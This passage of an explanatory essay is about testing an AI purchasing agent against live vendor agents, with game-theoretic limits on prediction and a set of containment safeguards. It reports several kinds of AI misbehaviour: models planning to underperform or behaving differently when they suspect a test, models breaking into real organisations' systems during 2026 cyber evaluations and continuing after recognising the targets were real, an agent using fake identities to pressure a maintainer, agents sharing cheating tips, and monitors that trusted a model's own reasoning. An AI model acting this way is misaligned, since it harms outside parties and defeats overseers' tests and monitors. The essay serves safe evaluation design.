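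The furniture maker could make the same mistake. Suppose B's agent gives 12% off in the last two days of any month when B is short of its sales target. A model trained on the records would recommend placing every order at the end of the month. Once B's staff see that the furniture maker always waits, they have no reason to keep discounting orders they would get anyway.

The other agents' policies, s, depend on the buyer's policy, p, so s becomes s(p). The company estimates s(old) from its dealings under the old buying policy and calculates J(new, s(old)), but in deployment it gets J(new, s(new)). A seller's reactions within one negotiation are already part of s. The critique concerns changes to s itself, for example when B's engineers rewrite their agent's instructions or when the agent learns from past customers.

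A mistake of this kind is self-correcting, because it comes to light when the promised savings fail to appear. Fudenberg and Levine point out that a self-confirming mistake may never come to light, since the company avoids the action that would expose it. In their analysis, however, self-correcting mistakes can be more harmful than self-confirming ones for patient decision-makers.

One approach is to look for causes that stay the same when policies change, such as what people want. A model that derived B's discounts from its sales targets would predict that the discounts would disappear, while a model that imitated B's past messages would not. But the company would have to know B's targets and costs, which B has good reason to hide from a customer.

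### Can two learners predict each other?

The company could keep updating its model while B keeps updating its agent. Game theorists have long studied whether the model's predictions would eventually become accurate, and the best-known theorems appear to conflict.

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives an encouraging result. In its model, players repeat the same game forever. Each knows its own payoffs, chooses the best strategy given its beliefs, and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, each player comes to predict the future course of the game accurately. It is enough for the beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give the others' actual strategies some positive probability, however small.

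That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. The company's beliefs contained no grain of truth because its list of types left out the seller that conceded five times and then stopped. The theorem also covers only the moves the players actually make, so two players can predict each other's moves perfectly and still be wrong about how the other would answer an offer that neither ever makes.

No starting list, however long, can cover every opponent. For any method of forecasting whether an opponent will go left or right, there is a strategy that goes left whenever the method gives left a probability of 50% or less, and right otherwise. Every forecast against that strategy is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

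A real vendor has no reason to behave so perversely, but *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that sensible behaviour can also make prediction fail. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. If each player can learn to predict any strategy up to some level of complexity, the best reply to such an opponent must exploit that ability, which makes the reply more complex than any strategy the players can learn to predict. Each player then chooses a strategy that the other was certain it would not choose.

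The result assumes that the lists satisfy a diversity condition called neutrality, which prevents the theorist from choosing them to suit a particular equilibrium, and that neither player has an action that is always at least as good as the others. In some games the players must also be impatient, though in matching pennies the result holds for any degree of patience. Nachbar adds that the result means prediction may fail, not that it must or probably will. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need only be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy on the list. With that weaker requirement, rational learning is possible in many of the same games, including those in which players gain by coordinating.

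*On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) reaches a stronger conclusion without restricting the players' beliefs or learning methods. In its version of matching pennies, the prizes are things like ice cream and crisps, and neither player knows how much the other likes them. If A is confident that B will show tails, A has a definite best choice. If B predicts well, she foresees that choice and shows heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Both can predict well only if they choose at random with the right probabilities. But a perfectly rational player randomises only when two options are worth exactly the same to her, and an exact tie has zero probability when tastes are drawn from a continuous range.

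They proved that, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other in certain two-player games. These games are close to zero-sum, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions. The proof assumes that the players are perfectly rational, that any uncertainty about payoffs is small, and that the players learn only from each other's actions.

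None of these theorems gives the likely error of a model of vendor B after 200 negotiations. Kalai and Lehrer's result concerns the long run, but the company may have only six months. The result on matching pennies with uncertain tastes depends on exact ties, but if B's agent is built on a language model, it will often choose at random between options that are only roughly equal. The buyer and seller also both gain from a deal, so the buyer doesn't have to be unpredictable at every step. Foster and Young note that an outside observer may still find stable averages in the behaviour of players who can't predict each other, so the company might forecast its average saving over a year quite well even if it can't predict B's next message.

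### When an agent recognises the test

Either agent in the negotiation may behave differently if it works out that it is in a test. This changes p if it is the buying agent and s if it is B's agent, and in both cases the company measures behaviour that it won't see in a real negotiation.

There is evidence that the tested agent can do this. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the written reasoning of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, in a test whose documentation stated that a high biology score would prevent the model's release. The model first planned to get some answers wrong, then wrote that this looked like a test of ethical behaviour and submitted the correct answers. Its reasoning suggests that it might have submitted wrong answers if it had not suspected a test. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites five papers from 2024 and 2025 as suggesting that models behave differently when they recognise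 an evaluation. It considers the risk especially high in simulated scenarios that are unlike anything language-model agents currently do. The models in those papers are older than today's, and staged dilemmas are very different from haggling over boxes, so the papers don't show how large the effect would be for a buying agent.

Even an agent that isn't trying to deceive anyone can behave well only during tests. In one experiment with digital organisms, researchers tried to prevent fast reproduction by checking reproduction rates during certain episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly in those episodes and quickly in all the others. A company that keeps rejecting buying agents that misbehave in its mock marketplace could likewise end up with one that behaves well only there.

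Kovařík and colleagues use a simple game to work out how much clean tests are worth. A coding assistant goes through 1,000 tests and then, if nobody has caught it writing insecure code, 10,000 real uses. The assistant has a 50% chance of being *misaligned*, which here means it prefers to write insecure code once in use. The value of the tests depends on what the assistant can tell about its situation.

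| The misaligned assistant | What it does | What 1,000 clean tests show |
|---|---|---|
| Has a fixed habit and doesn't plan | Misbehaves 1% of the time everywhere | It is almost certainly not misaligned (odds below 1 in 20,000) |
| Can always tell a test from real use | Misbehaves only in real use | Nothing |
| Can never tell, and gains nothing from good behaviour | Misbehaves about once in 1,000 tasks | Some reassurance: it had a 63% chance of being caught, and otherwise misbehaves about ten times in use |
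| Often sees a sure sign of real use | May wait for that sign | Possibly nothing, however many tests are run |

The last row matters most for a hybrid testbed. Live vendors make the test look more like real trade, but the gateway blocks binding orders, so the buying agent may never see a real payment confirmation. An agent that waited for one before misbehaving would pass every test. The company can reduce the differences between the test and deployment by making mock confirmations identical to real ones and by keeping out of deployment anything the test didn't contain.

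This model is deliberately simple, and Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading its results as facts about real systems. It assumes that the agent plans well and cares only about deployment. Most versions also assume that testers notice every failure, but a buying agent that slightly overpays a favoured vendor might appear to have made an honest mistake.

The company can test whether the buyer behaves differently when it recognises a test by running the same scenarios with and without an obvious sign that they are tests. If the buyer reveals its price limit in 2% of the marked runs and 9% of the unmarked ones, recognition affects its behaviour. Equal rates are harder to interpret, because the buyer may have recognised both kinds of run as tests.

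The live agent may recognise that it is being tested. Manufacturers have often built products that detect tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars switched to a low-emission mode when their software detected an emissions test, and some smartphones speed up when they run a well-known benchmark. Vendor B could do something similar without being dishonest, since many sales teams offer their best terms to customers who seem to be trying them out. A new account that sends dozens of similar enquiries and never buys is easy to recognise as some sort of trial.

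Paired runs don't correct for this, because a model trained on how B's agent behaves in tests will be as generous as the agent itself. The company needs a comparison from outside the test, such as the prices its purchasing staff got from B's agent last quarter.

### Asking the missing questions

The most direct way to fill a gap in the records is to create the missing situation. A single 44-cent bid would show whether B is the easygoing seller or the touchy one. This is *active probing*, the experimentation that Fudenberg and Levine say is needed to escape a self-confirming equilibrium. With B's permission, the company can start with the offers the coordinator flagged.

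If B turns out to be touchy, a probe will lose the company its account, so the company should arrange with B beforehand to use a separate one. Repeated probes may also lead B's agent to expect low bids from this customer. Each probe tests only the situation it creates. Fudenberg and Levine report that patient players experiment enough to correct false beliefs about what follows a single departure from normal play, but that false beliefs about what follows two or more departures can persist. The company may learn how B responds to a low bid but never learn how it responds to a low bid that follows a cancelled order.

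### Planning for more than one seller

Where probing is too expensive, the company can keep every plausible model that fits the records and test the buyer against each one. In the table, the third seller behaves normally until next spring and then breaks off talks with any customer who haggles. When talks break off, the company has to buy elsewhere in a hurry and pays more than the list price.

| Buyer's policy | Savings with the easygoing seller | Savings with the touchy seller | Savings with the late-changing seller |
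|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 9% | 0% | −5% |
| Patient | 6% | 4% | −3% |
| No haggling | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A *worst-case test* scores each policy by its lowest result. With only the first two sellers on the list, the patient policy scores highest, at 4%. This result is useful because the company doesn't know which seller it faces, and the patient policy does tolerably well with both.

Adding the third seller changes the rule's recommendation to never haggling. The main objection to worst-case tests is that somebody can always imagine a seller so bad that the safest choice is to trade very little. The company can't use its records to rule out the third seller, because that seller doesn't change until next spring and so fits all of them. A company that followed the rule strictly would give up most of its savings to guard against an event that may be very unlikely.

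One reply is to choose the policy whose largest *regret* is smallest. Regret is the gap between a policy's result with a seller and the best result any policy could get with that seller. The largest regret is six percentage points for the firm policy, four for the patient one and eight for not haggling, so the patient policy is the best choice even with the third seller included. A seller with whom every policy does badly has little influence on the choice.

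Another option is to trust the best model only partly. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) developed a poker method called the *restricted Nash response*. It assumes that the opponent follows the fitted model with a chosen probability w and otherwise plays whatever hurts the player most. A player who sets w to 1 trusts the model completely and risks heavy losses if it is wrong, while setting w to 0 means ignoring the model and preparing for the strongest possible opponent. In their experiments, giving up a small part of the winnings against the modelled opponent made the player far harder for others to exploit.

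For the first two sellers in the table, suppose the fitted model is the easygoing one and the free opponent may act like the touchy one. The firm policy then saves 9w per cent and the patient policy saves 4 + 2w per cent, so the firm policy is better only if w is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. The company only has to decide whether it trusts the model more or less than that.

The method fits poker better than trade, where a seller that did everything possible to reduce the buyer's savings would lose many orders. The company can make its worst cases more believable by allowing only behaviour that could plausibly be profitable for B. Closing the account of a customer who bids too low might qualify, if it discourages others from bidding low. Breaking off with everyone who haggles probably wouldn't, unless B had more orders than it could fill. If the company still worries about that case, it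 can keep a second supplier on contract so that it doesn't have to buy in a hurry if talks with B break down.

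## Keeping outside systems safe during a test

A 44-cent probe puts both the furniture maker and vendor B at risk. If the buying agent follows the bid with an order the company never meant to pay for, B may set aside 20,000 boxes and turn away a real customer. Simulated sellers have no real stock to set aside, so this risk begins when the company connects an outside agent.

### Three directions of harm

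The tested agent can harm outsiders. The buying agent might flood B's agent with requests, invent a complaint to gain leverage, or write to a fourth vendor that never agreed to take part. That vendor gains nothing from the test and may never find out who caused the trouble.

Harm can also pass from a live agent into the testbed. A vendor's message may contain text that the buying agent treats as an instruction, like the prompt injections in Magentic Marketplace. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The vendor need not be hostile, because its agent may be passing on someone else's text. If the text enters the buyer's memory and the coordinator doesn't wipe it, it can also spoil later runs.

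Finally, the live participants can harm each other even if the buyer behaves perfectly. If the mock marketplace displays every offer, vendor A's agent may learn to match vendor B's prices and keep doing so after the test. The furniture maker's suppliers would then have stopped competing on price because of its own test. ARIA will have to manage this kind of harm constantly in its planned arena, where red teams attack other entrants' agents.

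Bad behaviour may also spread between agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson discusses OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test and shared tips on a hidden message board. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. Anderson cautions that the agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. All of them also belonged to one company, so the case is weak evidence about agents with different owners.

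Private data can leak in any of these directions. The buying agent has the company's price limit, its production schedule and each vendor's quote, and it may reveal A's quote to B. The company can give the agent an invented limit and schedule, but A's quote is real. Publishing the logs so that others can check the results could also reveal B's discount rules.

The buying agent may also commit the company to a contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about discount fares. If the buying agent orders 20,000 boxes at 55 cents, the company may owe B $11,000, even if its own records label the order a test. B faces the same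 risk if its agent offers boxes below cost.

### Permeable and impermeable markets

The Google DeepMind paper *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *sandbox economy* for a market in which AI agents trade with each other. Such a market is *permeable* if it and the human economy can affect each other, and *impermeable* if it is sealed off. Tomašev and colleagues expect agent markets to become highly permeable unless people deliberately design them otherwise.

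A test can block some things and let others through. In a mock marketplace with play money and live vendors, no real payments are made, but messages still reach the vendors. Even if the gateway blocks every order, the buyer can reveal A's prices to B's agent, which can retain them. For each connection, the company therefore needs to list whether messages, files, money, goods and memories can each cross it.

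Each added connection to an outside system tends to increase both realism and exposure. It exposes the test to behaviour that the company did not foresee, but it can usually also let the test affect outside systems in unforeseen ways. For example, if the company lets the buyer search the web, as a human buyer would, the agent may find a damaging review of vendor C that no engineer would have thought to write. It may also fill in the contact form on a stranger's website. A read-only connection prevents that, but the search company can still learn something about the furniture maker from a search for "20,000 boxes by Friday".

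The number of connections can also grow faster than the number of agents. A buyer and ten vendors need ten connections if the vendors can talk only to the buyer, but 55 if any agent can message any other.

### Real attacks during tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had attacked real systems during tests. The tests were capability and security evaluations in which the agents were told to break into something, often with some of their usual safeguards switched off. None was a hybrid testbed, and the outsiders had not agreed to take part, but the incidents show what can happen when a test has a live connection.

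Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The test environment belonged to Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

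Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and used one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed anything.

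Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July and has since resumed them under new rules, set out in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Evaluations now run without internet access by default, and testers must check the configuration before each one. The instructions must state what is in scope, and a monitor must watch each run, end it if the model goes out of bounds, and alert a person. Anthropic has asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the same rules.

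The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave models internet access during a security challenge so that they could download tools. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

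AISI's general security monitoring triggered an alert on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI now requires a justification for giving a test internet access. It is also introducing live monitoring, finer control over network traffic, and checks that each task can be solved within its rules.

Less is public about the other two cases. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta confirmed in early August that a mistake by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, names the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites an unnamed source who said it had also changed the other company's internal systems.

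Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test by Irregular in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. In Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google says that Gemini stopped each time it identified a company as real, that no harm resulted, and that Irregular has changed its procedures. Irregular says it told the AI companies concerned in late July.

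Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario, in which a fictional company had the same name as a real one. Irregular turned that evaluation off and plans to recheck invented names before every run. Its explanation is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, which describes a different scenario for each of its three incidents. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* adds that Irregular did not say how many incidents occurred in total.

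### Lessons for live connections

These failures can be too rare for a small pilot to reveal. Irregular says they occur in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of one in 10,000, the furniture maker would have a 3% chance of seeing such a failure in 300 runs and a 39% chance in 5,000. AISI found them in 8% of its runs, but it used different models and tasks, and its agents had open internet access in every run. AISI's runs were also not independent, since some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Neither figure predicts how a buying agent will behave, because a buying agent is not instructed to break into anything.

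An agent that is told its surroundings are harmless may be less careful, even when they aren't. If the furniture maker's instructions say that all the sellers are simulated, the buyer may lie to vendor B more freely than it would to a seller it believed was real. Anthropic now advises testers to write "you should not access the internet" instead of "you do not have internet access". The furniture maker could similarly tell its buyer to treat every seller as real. This would not make the test less realistic, since every seller will be real in deployment.

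An agent's own account of what it is doing is also unreliable. In July, Anthropic said its models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In a later assessment, it withdrew that claim and concluded that the models had been biased towards believing the systems were part of the exercise. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original run after editing the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

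Anthropic also tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. One type would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. The gateway should therefore judge a message by where it is going and what it does, and ignore the agent's explanation of why the message is harmless.

A tester also cannot count on the agent to stop. When Anthropic reran the research model that had stopped on its own, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns. Google reported that Gemini stopped in all three cases, which is encouraging, but three is a small sample and Google has not published a similar experiment.

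Impossible tasks add to the danger. Errors in some of AISI's instructions made agents believe they could not succeed within the rules, though other agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed. If no seller in the packaging test can deliver 20,000 boxes in ten days at 60 cents, the buyer may start looking outside the approved list. Impossible orders will arise in deployment too, so the company should test how the buyer handles them, but only with simulated sellers.

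Finally, incidents are often discovered late. Anthropic missed a fourth incident, from January, in its first search and found it in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The furniture maker can spot problems more easily because any message from its buying agent to an unapproved address is already a warning, whereas Irregular's monitors must pick out a forbidden attack from thousands of permitted ones.

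### Safeguards for the buying agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three settings by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may agree on shared rules, or the agents may interact in an open environment with no central authority. In each successive setting, the deploying organisation can apply fewer of the controls on its own. The packaging test moves from the first setting to the second when the vendors connect, so the company then needs their help with most of its safeguards.

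Protecting outside systems should start with written consent from a person at each operator who is entitled to give it. Laws against computer misuse in Britain and the United States depend heavily on whether access was authorised, and a sales agent's reply of "yes, go ahead" does not establish that it was. The agreement should state which orders, if any, are binding, what the company may record and publish, and who pays if something goes wrong. Consent also has to cover anyone the vendor's agent may contact in turn, such as a courier. Asking for consent makes the test less realistic because the vendor knows about it and may prepare. If B agrees to a three-month period and lets the company choose the days, its staff will find it harder to prepare for a particular run.

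The gateway should allow traffic only to approved destinations, meaning the three vendors and the services the buyer needs in order to run. With this restriction, the buyer can't discover new suppliers, check prices elsewhere or fall for a fake review site. Saved copies of web pages restore some of these possibilities, but they go out of date. Simulated sellers can have addresses ending in ".example", which the internet's naming rules reserve so that they never belong to a real business, but such odd addresses may reveal that this is a test.

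*Test accounts* keep experimental orders out of a vendor's real sales records and keep the company's payment details away from the buying agent. Like the new accounts used in place of a memory wipe, they have no history. An account with an invented history would help, if B is willing to create one.

*Spending caps* limit the loss when the other safeguards fail. The company needs a cap on the total as well as on each order, because fifty $1,000 orders would cost $50,000. A $1,000 cap on each order allows only about 1,800 boxes at 55 cents each, so the test can't show how the buyer negotiates a discount on 20,000. A cap on payments also doesn't stop the buyer from promising future business.

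With *reversible or delayed transactions*, an order might take effect only after 24 hours, and either side could cancel it before then. The delay gives staff time to find mistakes. But because the order can be cancelled, B's agent may hold back its best price until it knows that the buyer is committed. Cancelling also can't undo everything. For example, B's agent will still have A's price after B puts the boxes back on the shelf.

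*Human approval* of each binding order prevents the most expensive mistakes, but the test then measures the agent and its supervisor together. The company can separate the agent's decisions from the supervisor's by recording what the agent proposed before anyone approved it. Approval also slows the negotiation and tires the reviewers. At two minutes each, a thousand approvals take 33 hours, so it may be better to require approval only for unusual or large orders.

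The company should write its *stop rules* before the run and have the gateway enforce them. It might stop the run if the buyer contacts an unapproved address, reveals another vendor's quote or exceeds a cap, or if the logging fails. An abrupt stop can leave B with a half-finished order, so the procedure should include cancelling orders and releasing stock. Stopping also prevents the company from seeing how the agent would have behaved later, including whether it would have corrected itself. The company should count these runs as failures instead of dropping them, or its average will look too good.

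Each operator also needs an *incident contact*, a named person who is available during the test and can halt it. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and notified the organisations the following Monday, though at first it could reach only two of them. This safeguard reduces realism the least, although vendors' staff who know whom to call may interrupt hard bargaining they would otherwise have tolerated.

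Using all eight safeguards at full strength may make a test so artificial that the company would learn more from a good replica. If the company only wants to know how B's agent haggles, it can block all orders and do without caps, delays and approvals.

### Moving up in stages

The company can relax some of these safeguards as evidence accumulates. The numbers in the table are examples, and the company should set its own before the first run.

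| Stage | What the buyer meets | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Closed simulation | 100 simulated sellers and no outside connection | 3,000 ordinary runs without an attempt to contact an unapproved address or exceed a cap |
| Replicas | Frozen copies of the vendors' agents and of the ordering system, still sealed off | The gateway blocks 200 planted violations, and cancelling an order works every time |
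| Consenting live agents | The vendors' own agents, with play money at first and then small orders | Savings stay within two percentage points of the replicas' prediction, and the vendors' records match the gateway's log |
| Limited deployment | Real orders of up to $1,000, with staff watching | No more than four bad contracts in 500 orders |

If 3,000 simulated runs produce no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is 0.1% per run. If that limit also holds with live vendors, the chance of a violation in 50 live negotiations is at most about 5%. It may not hold, because the buyer may recognise the simulation or a vendor may say something that no simulated seller did. The second stage therefore tests the gateway rather than the buyer. If the gateway blocks all 200 planted violations, it probably misses fewer than 1.5% of violations like those, though a buyer trying to get around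 it may try something that nobody planted.

Comparing records in the third stage can expose a gap that the gateway can't detect by itself. If B has eleven orders on file and the log shows ten, an order has reached B by another route. A gap in savings is less alarming, but the company should explain it before raising any limits.

Four bad contracts in 500 orders would put the true rate below about 2%. Whether that is good enough depends on how the company's human buyers perform. If it is, the company should relax one safeguard at a time. If it raises the cap and ends human approval in the same week, it won't know which change caused a new problem.

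Some changes require going back to an earlier stage. If the buyer is given a new language model, the test should return to the closed simulation, because the earlier runs measured a different agent. An update by vendor B requires less retesting, perhaps a few supervised negotiations with small orders.

### Which tests should never go live

There is a good case for never connecting tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network, to live systems. The agent has been told to attack, its safeguards are off, and the people it might hurt have not consented. Even a very low failure rate is hard to accept, because testers run these evaluations thousands of times and one successful attack can spread to strangers, as the software published by Mythos 5 did. AISI says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.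 In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose incidents.

The objection to complete isolation is that it hides failures that will appear in deployment. Irregular argues that security tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, so tests without it are less realistic. Irregular has a commercial interest in this view because it sells such tests, but the AISI incident gives the argument some support. The incident was the first time AISI had seen a model deceive real people in this way without specific prompting, and a fully isolated test would not have included real people.

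A simulation built afterwards does not fully replace the live test. Anthropic recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident in a closed environment, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Before each of these actions, the newer models stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic therefore can't tell how far the improvement would carry over to the real internet. Isolation may also fail. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face broke out of a sealed environment, so a closed test still needs monitoring and an incident contact.

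The case for isolation is stronger when testing dangerous capabilities. The tester mainly wants to know whether the agent can carry out an attack, and a replica can contain the same kinds of weakness as a real network. A replica can also provide much of what agents would otherwise get from the internet. AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, but a local store of those tools might have been enough. It remains important to know whether the agent would hold back if it knew that the victims were real, but testers should not put strangers at risk to find out.

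The company doesn't know how vendor B's agent will respond to the buying agent, and no sealed environment can fully reproduce that response. The vendors can also consent to haggling and agree on a limit to their losses. But the same language model may be able to both haggle and hack. The company should test for hacking in isolation, and the version it connects to the vendors should have only the tools it needs to send messages and place orders, with none for running code.
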